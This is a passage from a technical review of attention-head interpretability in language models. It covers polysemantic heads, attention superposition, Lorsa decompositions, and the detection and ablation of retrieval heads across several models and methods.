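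The head's weights explain this result well. Luger and colleagues compared the query for each country with the keys for cities, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The average was −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17. The query and key matrices therefore turn a positive similarity into a negative one, which gives a country's own cities lower attention scores.

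On ordinary text, the head's role is much less clear. Some of its strongest examples don't involve places, and others involve only places in the same region, with no odd one out. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The strongest pair of features was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambian feature at "a", which the tokens alone would not have shown.

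Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Across 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The drop for Zambia fits same-set suppression, but the gap between that median and Ivory Coast's 0.87 suggests that something else about Ivory Coast also matters. They think they have isolated one part of how the head handles places.

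Four heads are too few to show how common each pattern is, and Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated so cleanly. The case studies include no ablations, so they give good evidence about what the heads read and write but not about how much Haiku 3.5 depends on them.

### Can several heads share one job?

When one function is spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, the heads may not make sense individually. Researchers often discuss this together with polysemantic heads because polysemanticity and superposition go together in neurons, the single units of an MLP. For example, a neuron that responds to both years and split words writes the same vector in both cases, varying only in size, so later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. Luger and colleagues count this as superposition by definition.

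A head can do two jobs and keep their outputs separate, because its value vector has many entries (128 in Llama 3.1 8B). Even with only two entries, it could write (1, 0) for a year and (0, 1) for a split word, and a later component could read one entry and ignore the other. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

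The idea of attention superposition came from very small models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, researchers trained one-layer transformers on rules such as "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". One head can't follow both rules by attending to 0, because it reads the same value there whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

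Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* gave a simpler explanation for a model with two heads. The first head attends to the current token and always predicts 4 after 1 and 5 after 2. The second attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, so the two cancel. Two heads can implement a large number of these rules perfectly in this way, although trained models divide the work less neatly. The researchers were no longer certain that their example was superposition.

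Their next attempt, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), fit five attention functions into two heads. The functions formed a regular geometric arrangement, like that of features in toy models of neurons. But the researchers supplied the attention patterns and trained the model only to combine them, and superposition tended to disappear when the OV circuits were dense. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) suspect superposition in a two-layer model that had to learn 12,800 classes with eight heads per layer, but they call their evidence preliminary.

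### Evidence from larger models

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, provides evidence from a real language model. They trained 100,000 units to imitate the attention heads in a layer of an 18-layer model, and each unit could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted every unit to one head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. The restricted units also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

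In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how many of Pythia-160M's original heads it takes to account for 90% of the output of each of their own learned units. About half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two and another quarter from three or more. They say that about 25% of units are spread over multiple heads, but this breakdown puts the figure at about half, so the 25% may refer only to units spread over three or more.

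Luger and colleagues nevertheless write that they know of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model. Some of them also worked on *Progress on Attention*, which reported significant evidence for it a year earlier. The two statements are compatible because they use different standards of evidence. A confirmed example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. Statistics about learned units can't confirm such a case, because a unit may draw on several heads that can each be interpreted alone.

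For example, one of He and colleagues' units performs induction only for the word "you" and comes almost equally from two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, both already known as induction heads. Such overlap could also partly explain the disadvantage of restricting units to one head. Suppose one induction head responds to short matches and another mainly to long ones, and both copy names. Their attention patterns differ, so a unit tied to one head would miss part of what the two write together, and the imitation might need two units where one shared unit would do. The results make superposition more likely, but they don't rule out ordinary overlap between heads.

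### What learned units gain

He and colleagues call their method Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. Each unit has queries and keys as large as those of an original head, but its value is a single number and it can write in only one direction:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

Here $w_v$ sets what the unit reads from each token and $w_o$ is the direction it writes in. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of a layer, and only the 128 with the largest $z_i$ are active at each token. Training brings the units' combined output as close as possible to the original layer's output.

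Each unit does so little that it is often easier to describe than a head. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found separate units for induction on last names, for induction in Italian and for acronyms. In an automatic test, GPT-4o described each unit and then predicted its activity from the description. By this measure, the units were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features.

The units also give a more detailed picture of the arithmetic heads that Bair and colleagues found in layers 15 and 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. For "36 + 62 =", three units in layer 16 respond to the first number. One responds when it is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three units in layer 15 do the same for the second number. A head that seems to fetch a number in one operation may therefore be performing several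 narrower ones. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now uses Lorsa units, together with similar replacements for MLPs, to trace circuits in Qwen3-1.7B.

### Functions that need many directions

Each Lorsa unit writes in one direction, so it is a poor fit for a function that needs many output directions. An induction head, for example, can copy almost any token, and each token needs its own output. Lorsa therefore has to split induction into a unit for "you", a unit for last names and many more. It splits succession in the same way. Luger and colleagues argue that these functions may be easier to understand whole. If so, Lorsa replaces one simple description with hundreds of narrow ones.

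Jermyn and colleagues clustered units that use the same heads to see whether functions come in a few standard sizes, such as one direction for a simple rule and many for copying. They found a smooth range of cluster sizes, so there is no obvious number of directions to give each unit.

Learned units also do not explain why a head attends where it does. He et al. wanted to use smaller queries and keys than the original heads have, but this made the imitation much worse. To save computation, they let groups of units share queries and keys, so the units are not fully independent. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs of query and key features, but could not match the originals accurately with a reasonable number of pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features they added.

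Part of the difficulty may be that these methods treat one layer at a time. Jermyn and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on attention values from two layers, and it matched the accuracy of two separate autoencoders with about half as many active features. This suggests that some attention functions extend across layers, so no single head or Lorsa unit can represent them.

Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a simple case, such as splitting the line-width head into three. The answer-selection head would be a harder test. If it has one general function that needs most of its dimensions, a correct decomposition would return a unit about as complex as the head itself, and researchers would still have to work out what that unit does.

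## What are retrieval heads, and what happens without them?

The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 seems to help the model repeat something from its context. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for heads that do this in texts of up to 50,000 tokens. They called these retrieval heads and found some in every model they tested. In three of the models, disabling about 5% of the heads lowered the score on a simple fact-finding test to below 50 out of 100.

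### The needle test and the retrieval score

The test comes from Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Wu and colleagues used one needle that recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco, on a sunny day.

As the model writes its answer, they check where each head puts its largest attention weight. A head scores for a token if that weight falls inside the needle, on the same token that the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies in this sense, then

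$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

For example, the needle might be the ten-token sentence "Mia keeps her spare key under the blue flower pot", which the model repeats in full as its answer.

| Model writes | Head's largest weight falls on | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | the first token of the whole text | no |
| keeps | "keeps" in the needle | yes |
| her | "spare" in the needle | no |
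| spare | "spare" in the needle | yes |
| key | "key" in the needle | yes |
| under | "under" in the needle | yes |
| the | "the" in the haystack | no |
| blue | "blue" in the needle | yes |
| flower | "flower" in the needle | yes |
| pot | "pot" in the needle | yes |

The head copies seven of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.7. A weight counts only if it is the largest, however small it is. A weight of 0.2 on "blue" counts if no other token gets more, but 0.45 doesn't if the first token gets 0.5.

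The score also depends on how the model words its answer. If it wrote only "under the blue flower pot", the same head would copy four tokens and score 0.4. If the model answered wrongly and used none of the needle's words, every head would score 0.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, placing each of three needles at ten positions, from start to end, in haystacks of 20 lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score over the tests exceeded 0.1. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it already knew. Prior knowledge is harder to rule out for newer models, which may have seen Kamradt's needle in training, so *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses random strings instead.

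The score compares a head's attention with the whole model's output, but doesn't measure the head's own output. A copy-suppression head could therefore score well, even though it lowers the logit of the token it attends to. An induction head should also score well, because once the model has generated "spare", the head attends to "key" in the needle. Wu and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier research on induction heads by the size of the models and the tasks, but their score can't distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different score and found that the retrieval heads in Llama and Mistral models behave much like induction heads.

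Heads that retrieve information without copying it score zero. If the model is asked whether Mia keeps a key indoors and answers "No", no head can score, although some head must have carried the information from the needle. Several later detection scores are designed to find such heads.

### How many heads pass?

Wu and colleagues tested models with up to 34 billion parameters from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). They also tested Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that has several alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only some for each token. In every model, 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero, and the rest copied occasionally.

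The highest scores are far above the threshold. The *Retrieval Head* code repository (2024) lists the top ten heads in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 trained further on long texts. The first three score 0.94, 0.92 and 0.80, and the tenth scores 0.40.

The definition doesn't require a threshold of 0.1, however, and other researchers have used different ones. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) requires a score of at least 0.5. In the models that Wu and colleagues tested, only 0.1% to 0.8% of heads score above that. For a model with 1,024 heads, their percentages imply 31 to 61 retrieval heads at a threshold of 0.1 but only one to eight at 0.5. The figure of about 5% depends on the threshold, so it is less solid than the finding that a few heads copy far more than the rest.

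Heads with the same average score can also behave differently. One head could average 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens in every test, and another by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues measured how often a head copies at least one token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads did so in every context tested, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 did. The other retrieval heads depended more on the context and the token. Copying in every context is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because one token is enough and there were only three needles.

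### Do related models use the same heads?

Wu and colleagues next compared the pattern of scores between models. A base model and its variants were very similar:

| Base model | Variant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K (long-context training) | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat (chat training) | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B (mixture of experts) | 0.91 |

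These comparisons are meaningful because a variant normally starts from the base model's weights, so head 19 in layer 16 of one model corresponds to the same head in the other. Wu and colleagues presume that Mixtral was built from Mistral-7B, and the correlation of 0.91 fits that. The results are good evidence that retrieval heads form during the original training and that later training mostly keeps them.

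The correlations between families were all below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but the low correlations are weak evidence of that, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their matrices leaves a model's output unchanged. If two separately trained models each had one retrieval head in the same layer of 32 heads, the chance that those heads had the same number would be 1 in 32. The models could therefore have equivalent retrieval heads and still show a correlation near zero. Comparing how many retrieval heads each layer contains would be more informative, since the order of the layers is not arbitrary.

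Retrieval scores can also change within a model family while staying highly correlated. If every score rose in proportion, for example, the correlation with the base model would still be perfect. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, while further training extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The number of retrieval heads grew, and the original ones scored higher on average.

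Liang and colleagues also found that the needle test soon becomes too easy to measure progress. The model scored 100% after 50 billion tokens of this training, but the probability it gave to the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion.

### Masking the heads

To test whether models depend on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them, starting with the highest scores, and ran the needle test again with new needles. (Masking here is a form of ablation. Their code sometimes masks only a head's query. If that sets the query to zero, the head spreads its attention evenly and still writes an average over the context, so the result may differ slightly from zero ablation.)

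Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with its top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Masking 50 retrieval heads brought the scores of Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral below 50, while masking 50 random heads lowered them much less.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports similar results in newer models, using random five-character codes as needles and a simplified score. Zeroing 87 heads in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, and zeroing 58 in Qwen2.5-7B cut it to 58%. Zeroing the same number of random heads had no effect in either model. The drop in OLMo-2 may look especially sharp because an answer with four of the five characters right still counts as wrong.

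Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the needle test:

- In incomplete retrieval, the model gives part of the needle. For example, it recommends Dolores Park on a sunny day but leaves out the sandwich.
- In hallucination, it makes up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The retrieval heads then attend mostly to the first tokens of the text, where heads often put attention they have no use for.
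- In wrong extraction, it returns something irrelevant from the haystack. This also happened without masking, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

Incomplete answers began to appear once the heads scoring above 0.4 had been masked, and hallucinations became more common as more heads were masked. This suggests that weaker heads can still supply parts of the needle.

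Wu and colleagues also report that when an unmasked model hallucinates, its retrieval heads are inactive or only partly active, and their attention shifts to the start of the text. The low activity partly follows from the definition of a retrieval head, since a head can't score on a token the model never writes. The shift in attention is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the wording of the answer.

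They argue that masking affects whether an answer is factual but not whether it is fluent. That seems right when few heads are masked, but less so with many. With 100 retrieval heads masked, one model answered a question about an invented desert with a barely coherent sentence about gnomes in a forest. With 100 random heads masked, it listed the correct facts. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found that masking more than 60 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on competition mathematics from about 53% to below 10%. Either mathematics depends heavily on retrieval or masking that many heads does broader damage, and this test can't distinguish the two.

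### Document questions and written-out reasoning

The needle test is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 during more realistic tasks. For one task, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from paragraphs of recent news that was unlikely to be in Mistral's training data. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much Mistral's answer overlaps with the correct one.

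| Heads masked | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

Wu and colleagues report reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%, which match the differences in F1 points between masking retrieval heads and masking random heads, at 50 and 100 heads respectively. Compared with the unmasked model, F1 drops by 8.2 and 23.4 points. If at most 6% of this model's roughly 1,000 heads pass the threshold, around 40 of the 100 masked heads were not retrieval heads by Wu and colleagues' definition. Masking 50 heads is therefore a cleaner test of the heads they defined, and its effect is moderate.

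They also used GSM8K (mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions) to compare direct answers with chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Test | Intact | 50 retrieval | 50 random | 100 retrieval | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, direct | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
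| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, direct | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning needs retrieval heads because the model must refer back to the question and its earlier steps, whereas direct answers draw mostly on stored knowledge. Some of the masked model's errors fit this explanation. In one problem about the cost of clothes, it did not use the stated price of the shoes and instead used figures that were not in the problem.

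These results are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they seem. Direct answers to GSM8K were almost always wrong before masking, so masking could hardly make them worse. On a third test, MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, all scores were below 18 and masking changed them by only a few points, so MMLU is the only useful comparison. Masking 100 random heads also halved the chain-of-thought score on GSM8K, so long answers may be more sensitive to the loss of any heads, since one early mistake can make the rest wrong.

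Whether the information is in the context probably matters more than the style of answer. The news questions had direct answers, and masking clearly harmed those. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, provide more evidence from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. They chose heads by a different score and masked them on questions about images. Direct answers lost 24.3 percentage points on average and chain-of-thought answers lost 38.8. Masking did much more damage when they applied it while the model read the prompt as well as while it wrote the answer. Some retrieval therefore seems to happen before the model writes anything, and the score from Wu and colleagues can't detect it.

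Wu and colleagues ran all these realistic tests on one model, but some evidence suggests that the effect is more general. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, used the same detection method on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models for paragraph-length answers based on supplied documents. As they masked more retrieval heads, more of the statements in the answers lacked support in the documents, while masking random heads made no significant difference. The masked models' errors also resembled those of the unmasked models.

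### Using masked models to improve normal ones

If a model retrieves less well without these heads, steering it away from what it would write without them might improve retrieval. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tried this without any training. At each token, they run the model with and without its retrieval heads and combine the two probabilities:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{intact}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{\alpha}}$$

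Suppose the intact model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.4, while the masked model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$, "blue" scores $0.25/0.1 = 2.5$ and "red" scores $0.16/0.6 = 0.27$, so the narrow lead for "blue" becomes a wide one. In practice, $\alpha$ is larger when the model is less certain.

This method raised accuracy on questions where the supplied passage contradicts common knowledge, from 60.6% to 66.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.1% to 79.8% for the 70B model. An older method that contrasts the model's predictions with and without the passage reached 74.2% and 84.7%, so masking retrieval heads is apparently an imperfect substitute for hiding the passage.

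Huang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on both good answers and answers generated with 100 retrieval heads masked, with a marker at the start to show which was which. The 7B model's average faithfulness score was 82.4, compared with 73.0 after ordinary training on good answers. Part of the gain may come from contrasting the trained model's predictions under the two markers when it generates text.

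Ma and Okazaki targeted long-context ability in general. Their method, RetMask, has the model answer each ordinary user request twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked. They also included the most useful control, which was to mask other heads instead. In one example, the model with masked retrieval heads shortened the name of a company in the request to the name of its city and got the street address wrong. With other heads masked, it reproduced both correctly.

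They then trained the intact model to prefer its own normal answers, using direct preference optimization, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over requests $x$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the normal answer becomes more likely relative to the masked one.

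The control used the same training, but on answers generated with an equal number of non-retrieval heads masked. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, at the longest context tested for each model.

| Model | Context (tokens) | Before training | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128K | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |
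| Qwen3-8B | 128K | 44.73 | 45.62 | 45.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 64K | 25.00 | 25.59 | 23.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 64K | 35.07 | 35.54 | 34.34 |

Llama-3.1 gained 2.28 points, but it also gained 0.79 from the control, so only about 1.5 points depend on the choice of heads. When Ma and Okazaki repeated the experiment with a different set of user requests, the advantage over the control was again about 1.5 points. In Qwen3 at this length, the advantage was negligible. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could easily be noise.

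The gains in Llama-3.1 were uneven across tasks. The score for writing answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and the score for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.73 to 18.16. The control improved citations much less and made ranking worse. Summary scores rose from 27.81 to 33.45, but the control raised them even further, so that gain had little to do with retrieval heads. The model already scored about 95 on the tasks most like the needle test, so it had little room to improve there. Heads selected for literal copying helped with citation and ranking, even though those tasks need more than copying.

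Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval, as in Llama-3.1, because other heads can't make up for the masked ones. The gains over the untrained models fit this explanation, but the largest advantage over the control was in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, where retrieval is spread over more heads, so four models are too few to settle the question.

Training also changed the heads it was meant to change. In Llama-3.1, the retrieval scores of the 40 heads masked to generate the training data rose by 0.051 on average, while the other heads' scores rose by only 0.001. The 40 heads may not have become better at retrieval, since their scores would also rise if the trained model repeated more of the needle in its answers.

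## Do different detection methods find the same retrieval heads?

Different methods find overlapping sets of heads, but the overlap is often small. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 heads that copy most on the needle test and the 32 that attend most from a question to the relevant text have 8 in common. This is partly because the methods measure different steps in retrieval. One head might help find the right passage, and a later head might write the answer.

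### Attention from the question

The copy-based score counts how often a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle token that the model is writing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measure attention while the model reads the question, before it has written anything. The question $q$ comes after a set of documents, and each head $h$ gets the score

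$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} A^h_{ij}$$

Here $D^*$ is the set of relevant documents and $A^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from question token $i$ to document token $j$. The score is the share of a question token's attention that falls on the relevant documents, averaged over all the question's tokens. If a question had two tokens, with shares of 0.3 and 0.1, the head would score 0.2. Zhang and colleagues averaged the score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories.

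A head can score well without copying anything, so this method can find heads that recognise a paraphrase. But like the copy-based score, it measures only where a head attends.

The two methods shared 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. With 1,024 heads in the model, chance would give about 1 and 4, so the two rankings are clearly related. Sampling noise seems to explain only part of their disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the query-focused ranking on three separate samples of 128 search questions, any two samples shared 51 to 53 of their top 64 heads. Changing the sample thus replaced about a fifth of the list, compared with half when switching to the copy-based method.

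Even small changes to the copy-based method can alter how it ranks heads. Bayram compared two versions in an OLMo model, one measuring where a head attends just before the answer and the other where it attends from the answer's own tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54.

Masking the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama 3.1 8B made it fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copy-based heads did much less damage, even though those heads were chosen on the needle test. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 query-focused heads also did more damage than masking 16 copy-based heads, but the gap narrowed at 32.

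### Using heads to rank documents

Zhang and colleagues also used the heads to search, ranking documents by how much attention 16 heads gave them. The table compares different choices of heads. "Search" is the average score on BEIR, a collection of search tasks, and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. "Chat" is the percentage of relevant messages among the five ranked highest.

| Heads used | Llama 3.1 8B, search | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Qwen2.5-7B, search | Qwen2.5-7B, chat |
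|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| 16 copy-based | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

The query-focused heads came from a different score and more realistic data. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues computed the query-focused score on the needle test. This gave search results of 46.8 and 30.9, so most of the improvement in search came from the score.

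They then had each model answer using only the highest-ranked passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was more than 10% better than with the full text, both on chat histories and on checking claims about whole books. Finding the right text and using it seem to be fairly separate abilities. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B ranked the right book chapters in its top five 94.6% of the time, close to Llama 3.1 70B's 98.2%. But the 3B model's accuracy on the claims was no better than with the full book (24.4% against 25.2%), while the 70B model's rose from 63.9% to as much as 76.7%.

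Later methods that use these heads include *DySCO* (2026), which generates text from long contexts, and *Re³Rank* (2026), which re-ranks search results. Ma and colleagues go further by having the model read the question without the document, then comparing the question's queries with keys computed from the document beforehand. In texts of 128,000 tokens, the 2,048 tokens picked out by 16 heads of Llama 3.1 8B included the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for a standard keyword search.

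A high query-focused score doesn't guarantee that a head can distinguish the right passage from similar ones. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore also penalise attention to distractors. If a head gives attention $s^+$ to the right document and $s^-_i$ to each wrong one, its score is

$$\frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t} + \sum_i e^{s^-_i/t}}$$

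where $t$ controls how much small differences count. Suppose one head gives 0.30 to the right document and 0.28 to a distractor, and another gives 0.20 and 0.02. The query-focused score prefers the first head. With $t = 0.1$, the contrastive score prefers the second, by 0.86 to 0.55.

With eight heads per model, contrastively selected heads beat query-focused ones by 0.8 to 3.8 points on average across BEIR in four models. The difference was largest in finding duplicate questions, where many wrong answers look nearly right. On that task, Qwen3-4B scored 61.0 with query-focused heads, 71.3 with all heads and 81.2 with contrastive heads. These results show how well a head's attention predicts relevance, but they don't show that the model's own answers depend on that head.

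### What a head writes towards the answer

Gema and colleagues score heads by their output. They use NoLiMa, a version of the needle test in which the model has to infer the answer from the needle's meaning. The copy-based score is of little use on NoLiMa because the token a head attends to rarely matches the token the model generates. The top head's average copy-based score falls from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

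Their score follows from the arithmetic of a head. A head's output is a sum with one term for each token it reads, so each term's effect on the answer can be measured separately. Let $u_y$ be the vector that the model multiplies with the final residual stream to get the logit of the answer token $y$. Reading token $j$ from position $i$ then contributes

$$\phi_j = u_y^T \left( A_{ij} W_O v_j \right) = A_{ij} \left( u_y^T W_O v_j \right)$$

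The first factor is the attention weight, and the second is how much the head would add to the answer's logit per unit of attention. In the example with "Yuki" and the Eiffel Tower, the two heads compare as follows:

| | Attention to "Eiffel Tower" | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution to "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 16.25 | 1.3 |

A method based on attention would choose head A, although it does nothing for the answer. Logit-contribution scoring chooses head B.

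A head might also raise the answer's logit wherever it looks, for example because the answer is a common word. To exclude such heads, Gema and colleagues subtract what the head would contribute from an average stretch of text as long as the needle. With $n$ tokens in the needle and $N$ in the whole context, the score is

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

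In their illustration, a 12-token needle sits in a context of 3,000 tokens. A head adds 4.7 to the answer's logit from the needle and 58.3 from the rest of the context. The 58.3 is spread over 2,988 tokens, so an average stretch of 12 adds only 0.23. The head's score is the difference, 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Gema and colleagues average this score over the correct answer tokens in all the tests the model passed.

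The score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head gets little or no credit if a later MLP turns its output into the answer. This could favour late layers, and in Qwen3-8B the ten highest-scoring groups of heads are all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. However, activation patching, which does count indirect effects, also found mostly late heads in that model.

The contrastive heads were instead in the middle layers. Tran and colleagues could delete the last half of a model's layers with almost no effect on ranking. If both patterns hold in the same model, the two methods would select almost entirely different heads, probably because the contrastive method detects heads that find the passage, while the other detects heads that generate the answer.

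### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Gema and colleagues tested six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. The table shows Qwen3-8B's score on NoLiMa after they ablated 50 heads chosen in different ways. The intact model scored 0.401.

| How the 50 heads were chosen | Score after ablation |
|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |
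| Attention to the needle, less attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Copy-based, scored on the needle test | 0.292 |
| Copy-based, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

The second row serves as a control, using the same subtraction as the logit-contribution score but with attention weights in place of contributions. In this model, it achieved about half of the logit-contribution score's advantage over the copy-based heads from the needle test, without measuring what the heads write.

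Ablating the heads selected by logit contribution brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. The attention-based control did about as well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1, and better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads left the score at 0.118 with the control and 0.369 with logit contributions. Gema and colleagues tried correcting for the effect of later layers, but the correction helped only when they removed many heads, and it made the choice of the first few worse. Selecting heads by what they write is therefore more reliable across models, but not better in every one.

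The selected heads seem to be fairly specific to retrieval. Removing them changed accuracy little on three kinds of question that need no context: which country a city is in, well-known facts, and simple sums. In five of the six models, removing them also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test, although less steeply, so the heads are not specific to non-literal questions.

Results on other long-context tasks were mixed. In Qwen3-8B, removing the 50 heads cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which asks where an object is after a series of movements. But across both tasks and all six models, removing these heads caused the largest drop in only 6 of 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing copy-based heads reduced accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1.

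### Is the test circular?

Gema and colleagues chose these heads for raising the answer's logit, so the ablation test could be circular. As a control, they removed the 50 lowest-ranked heads instead, which had little effect in any of the six models. All 50 have negative scores, which the researchers interpret to mean that these heads add to the answer mainly from outside the needle.

This control helps, but it is weaker than it seems. A head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit, as a copy-suppression head would, also gets a negative score, and we wouldn't expect removing it to hurt performance. The type of ablation matters too, because averaging a head's query makes the head attend roughly evenly, so it still writes an average of the context. A head that draws on the whole text might therefore keep much of its contribution.

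The other tests are better evidence against circularity. The heads were not chosen for raising the logits of correct answers on MuSiQue or BABILong, yet removing them severely hurt Qwen3-8B's performance on both. If the heads raised the logit of any correct answer, removing them should also have hurt factual recall.

### A group of heads or ten essential ones?

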